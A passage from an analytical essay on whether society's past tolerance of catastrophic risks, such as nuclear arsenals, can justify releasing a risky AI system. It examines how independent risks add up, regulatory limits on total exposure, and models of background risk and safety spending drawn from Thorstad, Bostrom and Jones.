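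This is the least convincing part of his case. Circumstances can justify some differences in spending, but anyone defending a gap of 150 to one needs to name the circumstances and explain why they are worth so many lives. Otherwise people could excuse any inconsistency by saying that the two cases are different, since any two cases differ in some way.

Hansson's later work shows how to criticise inconsistency without committing the fallacy. The European Union regulates genetically modified crops much more strictly than other crops. *Consistent risk regulation?* (Edvardsson Björnberg, Zetterberg and colleagues, 2019), which Hansson co-wrote, examined two modified crops and two conventional ones and concluded that differences in risk could not justify this divide. *Inconsistent risk regulation of food crops in EU* (2018), a summary from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU),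 explains that a crop's breeding method determines neither its risks nor its benefits. Some consumers have religious or existential objections to genetic modification, and these might justify legislation, but lawmakers would have to design it to address those objections.

The paper compares separate decisions to examine whether the legal distinction between modified and conventional crops reflects a difference that matters. It doesn't argue that Europeans must accept modified crops because they already accept conventional ones of equal risk. Lawmakers could remove the inconsistency by relaxing the rules for modified crops, tightening the rules for dangerous conventional ones, or doing some of both.

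General limits on risk can also withstand the objection, and Hansson himself gives one justification for them. If 300 people a year will die on a region's roads with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, a rule that minimises expected deaths will almost certainly save about 100 lives, because chance evens out over so many accidents. The rule offers no such assurance in a single choice between a one in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a one in ten chance of killing one person. The first option has half the expected deaths but could kill 50 people instead of one. Applying the rule to many such choices makes it almost certain again that it will save lives overall, but Hansson notes that no group of decisions is large enough to even out a nuclear war.

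A regulator therefore can't justify a limit on catastrophic AI risk the way it justifies one on faulty brakes. It might still set a limit to protect people's rights or to leave a margin for error. A risk below that limit could still be unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators in many industries forbid risks above a certain level, whatever it would cost to reduce them. If a risk falls between that level and a lower one, regulators require operators to keep reducing it until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

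So the objection shows that the argument from accepted risk fails as a proof, but comparisons still have some value as evidence. They are most useful when the options are alike. If two reactors have the same risk, output, cost and neighbours, a regulator who licenses only one owes the other's owner a reason. Comparisons also show how large a benefit would have to be to justify a risk. Very few benefits could justify a 10% chance of extinction, even if there were no safer way to get them. But the AI company cannot learn from the comparison with nuclear arsenals whether longer testing would remove most of the danger, or whether the people it endangers would share in the gains.

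## How separate risks combine

If the AI company in the example releases its system, people will face its risks in addition to those of nuclear arsenals. The executives compared these risks, but they also have to add them to judge the release.

Suppose that two catastrophes have probabilities p and q over some period, and that they are independent, so that neither makes the other more or less likely. The chance of escaping both is (1 − p)(1 − q), and the chance of at least one is therefore

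1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

Subtracting pq avoids double-counting cases in which both happen. This makes almost no difference when the risks are small. The arsenals' 2 in 1,000 and the AI system's 1 in 1,000 combine to 2.998 in 1,000 a year instead of 3.

With n independent sources, whose annual hazard rates are h₁ to hₙ, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

1 − [(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)]^T

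A single hazard with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 9.5% chance of causing one over a century. With two such hazards, the chance of catastrophe is 18.1%, and with ten it is 63%.

Suppose that accepting one hazard of 0.1% a year were a good enough reason to accept another of the same size. The second would then be an accepted risk too, and a third developer could cite it. Seven such hazards make a catastrophe within a century more likely than not, and 46 make it 99% likely. As more are added, the total risk approaches certainty, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own risk was no larger than one people had already accepted.

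The argument of dominant risk, which Kent encountered among physicists, allows even more risk because it compares each new risk with all the risks humanity already faces. If each new risk may equal the existing total, the total can double with every approval. Starting from 0.1% a year, ten such doublings would bring the annual chance of catastrophe to 64%. Some defenders wanted the new risk to be much smaller than the existing ones, but that only slows the growth. If each new risk adds a tenth of the existing total, the total still doubles about every seven approvals.

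The way risks add up matters much less when the risk used as a precedent is tiny. The asteroid test allows a risk of about one in a billion a year. It would take a million activities at that limit to reach 0.1% a year, and physicists will not build that many colliders. But the risks cited as precedents in the AI debate are often millions of times larger, so a handful of them is enough to make the total risk serious.

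A defender could also say that the argument can be used only once, and that society should stop before the total risk gets too high. That is reasonable, but whether a risk is acceptable then depends on a limit on the total. The defender has to say what that limit is and why this developer, rather than the next one, should be allowed to use what remains under it.

### When catastrophes share a cause

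Real catastrophes are often not independent. For any two events, the chance of at least one is p + q minus the chance of both, and the chance of both can't exceed the smaller of p and q. So for any number of risks, whatever the connections between them,

largest single risk ≤ total risk ≤ sum of the risks (or 1, if the sum is greater)

Two hazards that each carry a 9.5% risk over a century together carry a risk of between 9.5% and 19%. Ten such hazards together carry a risk of between 9.5% and 95%.

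The total is at the lower bound when all the catastrophes would happen in the same circumstances. Suppose two AI companies rely on the same safety method, which will either work for both of their systems or fail for both. The second system then adds nothing to the chance of at least one catastrophe. The total is at the upper bound when no two of the catastrophes would ever happen together.

A company that wants to use the lower bound has to show that its risk almost entirely overlaps with an existing one, because a moderate correlation reduces the total risk only slightly. For example, if a century with one of the two catastrophes is three times as likely as an average century to contain the other, the total falls from 18.1% to 16.3%.

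Overlap is also less reassuring when people would survive the first catastrophe. Extinction can happen only once, so a second cause of it in the same circumstances may add no harm. But the catastrophe in the running example kills a tenth of humanity and could happen twice. The expected number of catastrophes is p + q however closely the two risks are linked, so overlap leaves expected deaths roughly unchanged and makes the worst case worse.

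These bounds also require probabilities for a world where both activities go ahead, because one danger can raise another. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists war among the things that could increase the risk from AI. Bostrom considers the opposite direction, in which AI systems just short of general human ability spread the means to make biological weapons or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war. If the company's system raised the arsenals' risk from 2 to 3 in 1,000, the release would add about 2 in 1,000 to the total. The company's figure of 1 in 1,000 might be accurate for accidents with its system but would leave out half of that increase.

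### Limits on the total

Regulators of some ordinary hazards have for decades accounted for how risks from separate sources add up. The International Commission on Radiological Protection writes the recommendations behind nearly all national rules on radiation. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP, 2007) maintains limits on the total dose a person may receive from all regulated sources. It also calls for "constraints", which NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, describes as the doses tolerated from individual sources.

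The limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, though Radiopaedia's *Dose limits* notes that a higher dose is allowed in one year if the five-year average stays within the limit. Adding doses makes sense because the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) assumes that, at low doses, cancer risk rises in a straight line with the dose and no dose is entirely safe, according to *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* (Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues, 2009). The commission puts the chance of a fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert, or one in 20,000 for 1 mSv. Three sources that each give someone 0.3 mSv are therefore about as dangerous to that person as one source that gives 0.9 mSv.

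While the commission was drafting its recommendations, NEI Magazine reported that the commission had first proposed a constraint of 0.3 mSv a year and was moving towards 1 mSv, the same as the existing limit. A person could receive the maximum dose from each of three plants under the lower constraint and stay within the limit, but a single plant could use up the whole limit under the higher one. The final recommendations kept the limit on the total dose, and constraints for public exposure are meant to be lower than it.

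The commission also does not treat natural radiation as a precedent for allowing more. People receive about 2.4 mSv a year on average from rocks, radon gas and cosmic rays, but the limit for all regulated sources combined is less than half of that. If accepting one risk justified accepting another of the same size, each nuclear plant could add another 2.4 mSv a year.

Cooper and colleagues explain that the commission's earlier rules separated "practices", which add to people's exposure, from "interventions", which reduce it. The 2007 rules use different categories, but the dose limits still apply only to sources that somebody deliberately introduces or operates under regulatory control. So a homeowner who cuts the radon in a house from 10 mSv a year to 5 has done something sensible. A plant operator who gave the neighbours an extra 5 mSv would make them less safe and break the limit, even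 though their dose would be similar to the homeowner's.

American pesticide law also requires regulators to add up exposures. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's aggregate exposure to a pesticide. This includes residues in food and drinking water and sprays used at home, but not exposure at work. The Environmental Protection Agency must also consider the combined effects of different pesticides that harm the body in the same way. Organophosphates, for example, all disable the same enzyme in the nervous system, so a child who eats traces of five of them may be in danger even if each trace would be harmless alone.

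The agency's officials call this the "risk cup". Each approved use fills part of the cup, and once the cup is full, a manufacturer can't add a new use unless an existing one is reduced. Under this system an accepted risk counts against the next applicant, whereas people who argue from accepted risk use it to justify adding another.

Catastrophic risks are harder to budget for than radiation, which an inspector can measure in millisieverts. No instrument measures the chance of a nuclear war, and estimates of the risk from AI differ by factors of a thousand or more. Some researchers nevertheless propose dividing a risk budget among AI developers. Even without precise figures, the order of decisions can be the same as for radiation, with the total decided first and each source afterwards.

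### Does one more danger matter in a dangerous world?

A defender can accept all this arithmetic and still argue that an extra risk does little harm if the world is already very dangerous. Let λ be a constant hazard rate for extinction. The chance of surviving for t years is close to e^(−λt), and adding this up over all future years gives an expected survival time of

1/λ

That is 1,000 years if λ is 0.1% a year, and 100 years if it is 1%. A new hazard of size a shortens expected survival by

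1/λ − 1/(λ + a) = a / [λ(λ + a)]

Adding an annual risk of 0.1% to a background risk of 0.1% a year cuts expected survival from 1,000 years to 500. Adding the same risk to a background of 1% a year cuts it from 100 years to about 91, a loss of about nine years instead of 500.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) makes this argument about AI. It treats a superintelligence as one more agent added to the people and other agents who could already end civilisation. The loss in civilisation's expected lifespan from adding one agent falls roughly with the square of the number of existing agents, so a superintelligence would hardly matter in a world where many people could already end civilisation.

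The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in most detail in *High risk, low reward*. He starts from a model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This comes to 999 centuries' worth if r is 0.1%, but only four if r is 20%, roughly the risk that some prominent estimates imply. Lowering this century's risk from r to r − x adds xv/r to the expected value. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk therefore adds half a century's worth of value if r is 0.2%, but only half a year's worth if r is 20%. Adding a tenth of a point reduces the expected value by the same amounts.

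*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies this to a well-known estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%. In one version of the estimate, the programme costs $18 to $50 for each year of life it saves. When Thorstad includes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because some other catastrophe would probably cut short the future that the programme saved. He calls the result a "dialectical flip" because warnings that extinction is very likely, which are meant to strengthen the case for preventing it, weaken that case unless they come with further argument.

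Thorstad argues against the view that reducing extinction risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. He does not conclude that anyone may add new risks. Still, a defender of the AI company could use his models to make a much better argument than the bare claim that people put up with nuclear arsenals. That argument is also the most awkward one for people who think humanity is in great danger, because they already accept its main premise.

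One problem is that the background risk includes risks added earlier. The table starts with one hazard of 0.1% a year and adds more of the same size.

| Hazards of 0.1% a year | Chance of extinction in a century | Expected survival | Years lost by adding the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1,000 years | – |
| 2 | 18.1% | 500 years | 500 |
| 3 | 25.9% | 333 years | 167 |
| 5 | 39.4% | 200 years | 50 |
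| 11 | 66.7% | 91 years | 9 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 20 years | 0.4 |

The eleventh hazard takes away only nine years because the ten before it, the original and nine additions, have left so little to lose. Going from one hazard to eleven loses 909 years, but a developer who arrives last can claim responsibility for only nine of those years. A society that judged each new hazard this way would find each loss smaller than the one before, and could keep accepting hazards until it was ruined. If the later hazards can be removed, the same table supports removing them together, which would restore all 909 years.

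The calculation also has little bearing on people who are alive now. Other dangers reduce the value of the distant future, but they barely change the number of people a new risk can be expected to kill this year. Adding a 0.1% chance of extinction this year causes about 8 million expected deaths if there is no other danger, and about 7.9 million if there is already a 1% chance of extinction from something else.

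Another assumption is that the hazard stays constant. Many people who think the risk is high now also think it will fall, a view that Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. Suppose extinction risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%. By Thorstad's own calculation, reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. The person should do almost anything to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, death is practically certain and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

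Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far or fast enough. He argues that hopes for a wiser humanity are vague, and that economic models in which rich societies buy safety depend on doubtful assumptions. But he leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. In the discussion below Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper, one reader objected that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another replied that a paper should be about one thing. Both points are reasonable, but the omission limits what the paper can contribute to a debate about AI.

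Rejecting Thorstad's result doesn't require certainty that the risk will fall. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the result holds only if the risk is extremely unlikely ever to get close to zero, which is hard to justify. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant annual risk might be well below 0.1%.

Suppose the background hazard is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year, an average of about 0.5%. Expected survival is then the average of 10,000 and 100 years, which is 5,050 years. Adding a new hazard of 0.1% a year reduces this to the average of 909 and 91 years, which is 500 years, a loss of 4,550. If the background hazard were known to be 0.5%, the same addition would shorten expected survival by only about 33 years. The loss is larger under uncertainty because nearly all of the expected future lies in the possibility that the world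 is fairly safe, where an extra danger does the most harm. To treat the new risk as trivial, someone would have to be almost certain that the background risk is high and will stay high.

### Caution when other things may go wrong

Economists have asked whether an individual who already faces one risk should be more or less willing to take another. Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, studied this question for risks to wealth. They call people "risk vulnerable" if adding an unfair background risk, such as one that loses money on average, makes them more averse to any other independent risk. Equivalently, an unfair background risk never leads these people to take a gamble they would otherwise refuse, which is very nearly a rejection of the argument from accepted risk.

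Suppose a woman has $100,000 and values money logarithmically, so each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. She can bet on a coin flip that pays her $11,500 for heads and costs her $10,000 for tails. With no other risks, she should accept. But if she also faces an even chance of losing $50,000 in a lawsuit, she should refuse, because losing $10,000 would hurt far more if she had just lost half her money. The bet would then have to pay about $12,000 for heads to be worthwhile.

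Gollier and Pratt regard risk vulnerability as a natural assumption about people's preferences, but not everyone has to satisfy it. It also concerns losses that people survive. Death is different because a person can die only once. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that under reasonable assumptions a person who faces other mortal risks will pay less to reduce a given one. The effect can be substantial when the other risks are large, but it is negligible when they are small.

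Which result applies to a catastrophe depends on whether anyone would survive it. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity and wrecked the economy, the survivors would be like the woman who has lost the lawsuit, with much less to fall back on if something else went wrong. In that case, a high risk of nuclear war is a reason to be more careful with AI. Extinction is closer to Eeckhoudt and Hammitt's case, so the defender's reply still has some merit there. But their finding gives the defender little support if the background risk is 0.1% or 0.2% a year, which most people would call small.

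### Risks that remove other risks

A new activity that creates risks can still lower the total risk if it reduces existing dangers enough. Surgery, for example, is risky, but we accept it because it can prevent greater harm. A sufficiently capable AI could perhaps make the world safer overall by detecting new pathogens and helping governments avoid wars.

Suppose that launching such a system carries a one-off extinction risk x. Without it, humanity faces a constant hazard λ. If the launch succeeds, the hazard changes to λ′. Expected survival is 1/λ without the launch and (1 − x)/λ′ with it, so launching increases expected survival if

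x < 1 − λ′/λ

The break-even risk is 10% if AI would cut the other dangers by a tenth, 50% if it would halve them, and zero if it would leave them unchanged (λ′ = λ).

These limits are surprisingly high. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, accepting a 50% risk of extinction to halve it means trading 1,000 expected years for an even chance of 2,000 years or immediate extinction. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Anyone who would refuse the same bet for humanity should set the limit well below 50%.

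*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs faster economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, the planner will accept very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. If it falls more slowly, the planner will accept much more risk, and even more when growth is faster.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery uses the same formula but considers individual deaths, about 170,000 a day, in place of extinction. He assumes the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

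The fatal condition in this comparison is therefore mostly old age, which is why the limit is so high even though Bostrom needs no large estimate of nuclear or biological risk. It is also why he can ignore the fact that humanity could last for a very long time, while everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He notes that his earlier work, which also counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

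### Waiting for a safer launch

The break-even formula assumes that the choice is between launching now and never launching. A patient can often wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom's fuller models include this option. Suppose that safety research reduces the launch risk x at a proportional rate r each year. For humanity as a whole, waiting is worthwhile as long as x is above

(λ − λ′)/(λ + r)

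We find the limit by comparing the launch risk that a little more research would remove with the expected loss from staying exposed to the old hazard in the meantime. If research makes no progress, r is zero and the limit is again 1 − λ′/λ.

Reasonable progress in making the launch safer greatly lowers the highest risk worth taking. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and AI would halve it, that limit is 50% without this progress, but about 0.5% if research reduces the launch risk at a rate of 10% a year. Even if AI would permanently eliminate the background hazard, the limit would be only about 1%. If AI would halve the hazard, a launch that carries a 10% risk today should wait about 30 years, during which the background risk would total about 3%.

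Bostrom recommends much shorter delays, since people die of ordinary causes at 2.5% a year in his model, 25 times the hazard in this example. Even so, if safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 19%, and developers should wait about nine years to launch a system that starts with a 50% risk. He would also like developers to move quickly until they have a system they could deploy and then pause, because researchers can learn most about safety once they can study the real system.

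According to McAleese, delaying AI tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the other risks, and to raise it otherwise. Delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens. The AI company's comparison of sizes therefore matters here, but a smaller AI risk favours launching only because AI is supposed to reduce the other risks.

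In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach because it leaves out consent and how much existing people care about those who will come after them. He suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble. This is a serious argument against using the 97% figure to guide policy. Bostrom says that his models don't support any particular policy on their own. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development towards less careful countries or let computing power accumulate and make later progress more abrupt, so real delays may achieve less than the formula implies.

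### Net effect and past tolerance

Bostrom's calculation does not depend on whether people have accepted the old risks. If the public hated nuclear weapons, the hazard λ would be the same, and so would the benefit of reducing it. If people were content to live with a natural danger that AI could not affect, their contentment would add nothing to the case for AI, because λ and λ′ would be equal.

The value of λ should be the risk people would face under the best alternative to launching, which may differ from the risk they live with today. If governments could halve the background hazard without AI, an AI that did no more than halve it would have a break-even risk of zero. Bostrom similarly argues that an effective treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence could justify a much longer wait.

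The AI system in the running example adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year. To lower the total, it would have to cut the arsenals' risk of 2 in 1,000 by more than half. If it would help governments cut that risk to 0.5 in 1,000, the total would fall from 2 in 1,000 to about 1.5, and the company's executives would have a real argument for releasing it. But suppose governments could cut the arsenals' risk to 1 in 1,000 by themselves, by taking missiles off high alert and improving their warning systems. Releasing the AI system would then leave the world with a risk of 1.5 in 1,000 when it could have had 1.

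## Whether past tolerance was right

The argument from accepted risk works only if society was right to accept the earlier risk. The usual evidence is that people tolerated it, but people tolerate risks for many reasons besides approval.

Some people who live with a risk have no real choice. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, an article that shares its title with the 1981 book, discusses rules that cap the risk to anyone living at the boundary of an industrial plant. Such a rule treats a middle-aged worker who lives by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant opened. Both live with the same risk, but only the worker's decision is evidence of whether the plant is worth it. Fischhoff notes that British safety regulators prefer the word "tolerable" for risks that people accept until they can find a better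 trade-off.

Others object to a risk but have little influence over it. A voter who dislikes her government's policy on dangerous pathogens has one vote among millions, and that vote also has to reflect her views on taxes and schools. The people who decide may also bear little of the harm. It can fall on a few neighbours, as with Hansson's polluting factory, or on later generations, who have no say.

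People may also be wrong about a risk and never find out. Road crashes happen every day, so a country that underestimates the danger of a junction will soon have evidence of its mistake. If it underestimates the danger of an engineered pandemic, it may have no such evidence until the pandemic arrives. Successful precautions also do little to reveal the danger, because they prevent the disaster and then start to look like an overreaction. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) points out that hardly anyone credits the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, with the skin cancers it prevented.

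### Asking people about thirty risks

Starr had inferred people's preferences from accident records. In "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs asked people directly. They surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, handguns, motor vehicles, vaccinations, power mowers and nuclear power.

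The members judged how risky each activity was, how much benefit it brought, and what level of risk would be acceptable. They gave the safest activity a risk score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant they judged an activity to be 20 times as risky as the safest one. They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people took them voluntarily and how new they were.

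The members generally thought existing risk levels were too high, whereas they should have found most of them about right if society had already balanced risks against benefits. They also saw little systematic relationship between an activity's current risk and its benefit. When they adjusted the risks to levels they would find acceptable, however, they allowed more risk for more beneficial activities. Starr was therefore right that people will trade safety for other things, but these people did not think society had made the trades well. The nine characteristics, which reduced to two dimensions, also helped to predict how much risk the members would accept for a given benefit.

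Seventy-six members of one organisation cannot represent a country's views, and they did not have to pay for the extra safety they wanted. Many of them presumably drove cars themselves, but someone can sensibly use a car while thinking that cars should be safer, and accident records cannot reveal that attitude.

The members also knew little about how many people these activities killed. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching materials, gives their average guesses alongside technical estimates of annual deaths in the United States.

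| Activity | Technical estimate | League members' estimate | Technical estimate divided by members' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 150,000 | 6,900 | 22 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 100,000 | 12,000 | 8 |
| Motor vehicles | 50,000 | 28,000 | 2 |
| Handguns | 17,000 | 3,000 | 6 |
| Electric power | 14,000 | 660 | 21 |

These are geometric means, which give less weight to very high guesses than ordinary averages do. Even so, it would be odd to say that people who thought smoking killed 6,900 Americans a year had accepted 150,000 deaths.

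Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people underestimate common causes of death and overestimate rare ones, and that they exaggerate some causes relative to others that are equally common. So we cannot assume that better information would make people less willing to accept every risk, but their current behaviour is a poor guide to what they would accept if they knew the facts.

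### Catastrophes by governments' own standards

Governments have statisticians and economists, so they might judge catastrophic risks better than members of the public do. One way to check is to apply a government's ordinary rules for valuing safety to the catastrophic risks it tolerates.

Shulman and Thornley do this for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, considering catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. From published estimates of the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they derive a total risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. At that rate, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

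They then propose precautions, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. Together, they expect these precautions to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

If a catastrophe killed five billion of the world's nine billion people, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Lowering the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million people. At $7 million each, the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life, these lives are worth about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs now and gets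 the whole benefit in ten years. At an annual discount rate of 7%, the highest in the official guidance they use, the benefit is still worth $646 billion today.

This calculation excludes everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone, worth $517 billion, exceeds the cost. So the result does not depend on caring about distant generations or people in other countries.

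The weakest step is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which nobody can check. The estimate has some room for error, because on the same cautious assumptions the programme would break even at about 0.06 points, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that diplomacy and laboratory rules achieve almost nothing.

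The case for the pandemic measures is much firmer because it doesn't depend on an estimate of an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures would cost. The American government puts a much lower value on safety when it prepares for pandemics than it does on its roads. An AI company that cites the government's tolerance of pandemic risk is therefore citing what looks like a mistake by the government's own standards.

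### Why rare disasters get too little attention

Shared resources such as fisheries are vulnerable to the "tragedy of the commons", in which each user takes too much because the others bear most of the damage. Societies can learn from the damage and agree on limits. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that rare catastrophes are different because people cannot learn from experience how to manage them. Wiener considers this a better reason for precaution than uncertainty about the size of the risk.

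*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture by Wiener, lists three reasons why rare catastrophic risks are neglected. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no examples of a global catastrophe. Their concern does not rise in proportion to the number of victims. And the threat of punishment may do little to deter those responsible, because no court could collect damages if everyone had died. Experts often complain that the public worries too much about familiar hazards, but they worry more than the public about these rare ones. Public calm about a catastrophic risk is therefore weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

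In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (2017), Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that society often takes less care to protect "unpredictable" lives than "predictable" ones, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Lives are predictable if analysts can forecast fairly accurately how many people will die, as with road accidents, and unpredictable if most likely nobody will die but there is a small chance that many people will. One reason for the difference is that common methods tend to underestimate small probabilities. Another is that a company can rationally act as if such risks were smaller than they are.

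Suppose a laboratory company worth $50 million has a one in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a pathogen that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $5,000 a year. They would refuse to spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though it would spare everyone else about $100 million a year in expected damage.

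The managers of this laboratory will probably retire without seeing a release, but if their country has 1,000 such laboratories, it can expect about one every ten years. Lipsitch and his co-authors argue that, once risks are added up, deaths that look unpredictable to each company may be quite predictable to a government. They see no ethical reason to protect the people at risk less, and treat the shortfall as a market failure that regulation or insurance might correct. Society may "accept" many risks in this way, without anyone ever having decided that the total was worth it.

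### Using Covid-19 as a precedent for more caution

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones argues for spending more on AI safety by pointing to the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of their economic output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, which suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile.

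On its own, this would be open to the same objection as the company's comparison with nuclear arsenals, because Americans may have given up too much or too little in the pandemic. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount. The pandemic comparison is also loose because the 0.3% counts deaths that happened despite the precautions, whereas a sensible decision would depend on how many deaths the precautions could prevent.

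Jones therefore treats the pandemic as a suggestive benchmark and calculates the right amount separately. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. How much to spend then depends on how well the spending works. In the simplest version of the model, the best share of output to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

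Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1%, a value of 180 years and an η of just 0.01, the answer is about 1.8% of output.

In the baseline case of Jones's fuller model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of output a year for ten years. The average is 8.1% across ten million simulations that vary the assumptions and place no value on future generations. But in a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

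The AI system in the running example falls into that group under Jones's baseline assumptions. Over a decade, it gives each person about a 0.1% risk of dying. Jones finds that a risk this small would justify no spending if a year's output could remove only a quarter of it. That does not make the system acceptable. If longer testing would halve the risk for a few billion dollars, the company should still do it. Jones asks how much to spend on safety if developers will build AI anyway, and spending nothing could be the right answer even if nobody should have created the risk.

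### Accepting both or rejecting both

The company and Jones both start from something society already does but reach opposite recommendations. This is possible because a similarity between two risks can support tolerating both or tolerating neither.

If two risks are alike in every way that matters, including the benefits of taking them and the alternatives, then either both are acceptable or neither is, setting aside the danger of running both at once. The likeness does not settle which. The company says that people accept nuclear arsenals, so they should accept its system. A critic can reply that the company's system is plainly unacceptable, so people should stop accepting the arsenals.

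What we should conclude depends on how confident we were about each risk before we compared them. The odds that something is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If we start with separate judgements about X and Y and then learn that they must stand or fall together, the odds that both are acceptable are

odds for X × odds for Y

Suppose someone thinks it 60% likely that the arsenals are acceptable and 10% likely that the AI system is. Her odds are 1.5 and 1/9, which multiply to 1/6, or a probability of about 14% that both are acceptable. The comparison has made her slightly more favourable to the AI system but much less favourable to the arsenals. If she had started out 95% sure that the arsenals were acceptable, her odds for them would have been 19, and she would now think it 68% likely that both are acceptable.

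An executive who uses this argument therefore relies on the audience being more confident that the precedent is acceptable than that the new risk is unacceptable. That may be a reasonable assumption with something like vaccination. Nuclear arsenals are a poor precedent to cite, because many people who have thought about them are appalled by them.

A third response is to look for a difference between X and Y. People who are sure that only one is acceptable have some reason to think the two are less alike than they seem, but they should eventually be able to name the difference.

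### What long practice can show

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that existing practices are better than random guesses. People have had a long time to notice flaws in them, and a practice that survives may reflect knowledge that no analyst has written down.

The bioethicist David Wendler makes a careful version of this reply about medical research on children. Researchers sometimes want to expose children to a small risk in a study that will not benefit them, and young children can't consent. American regulations adopted a rule that limits such risks to those of daily life. Wendler objects that people ignore everyday risks for psychological reasons, and that this does not make it ethical to impose equal risks on children.

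In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, Binik (2017) accepts that people are bad at estimating risks but thinks their everyday choices are still reasonable. Parents deciding whether to take a child to the shops ask whether they need groceries, without looking up accident statistics. If they learned that driving was much more dangerous than they thought, most would probably still go. In Binik's view, people accept such risks because avoiding them would mean giving up too much of what makes life worthwhile.

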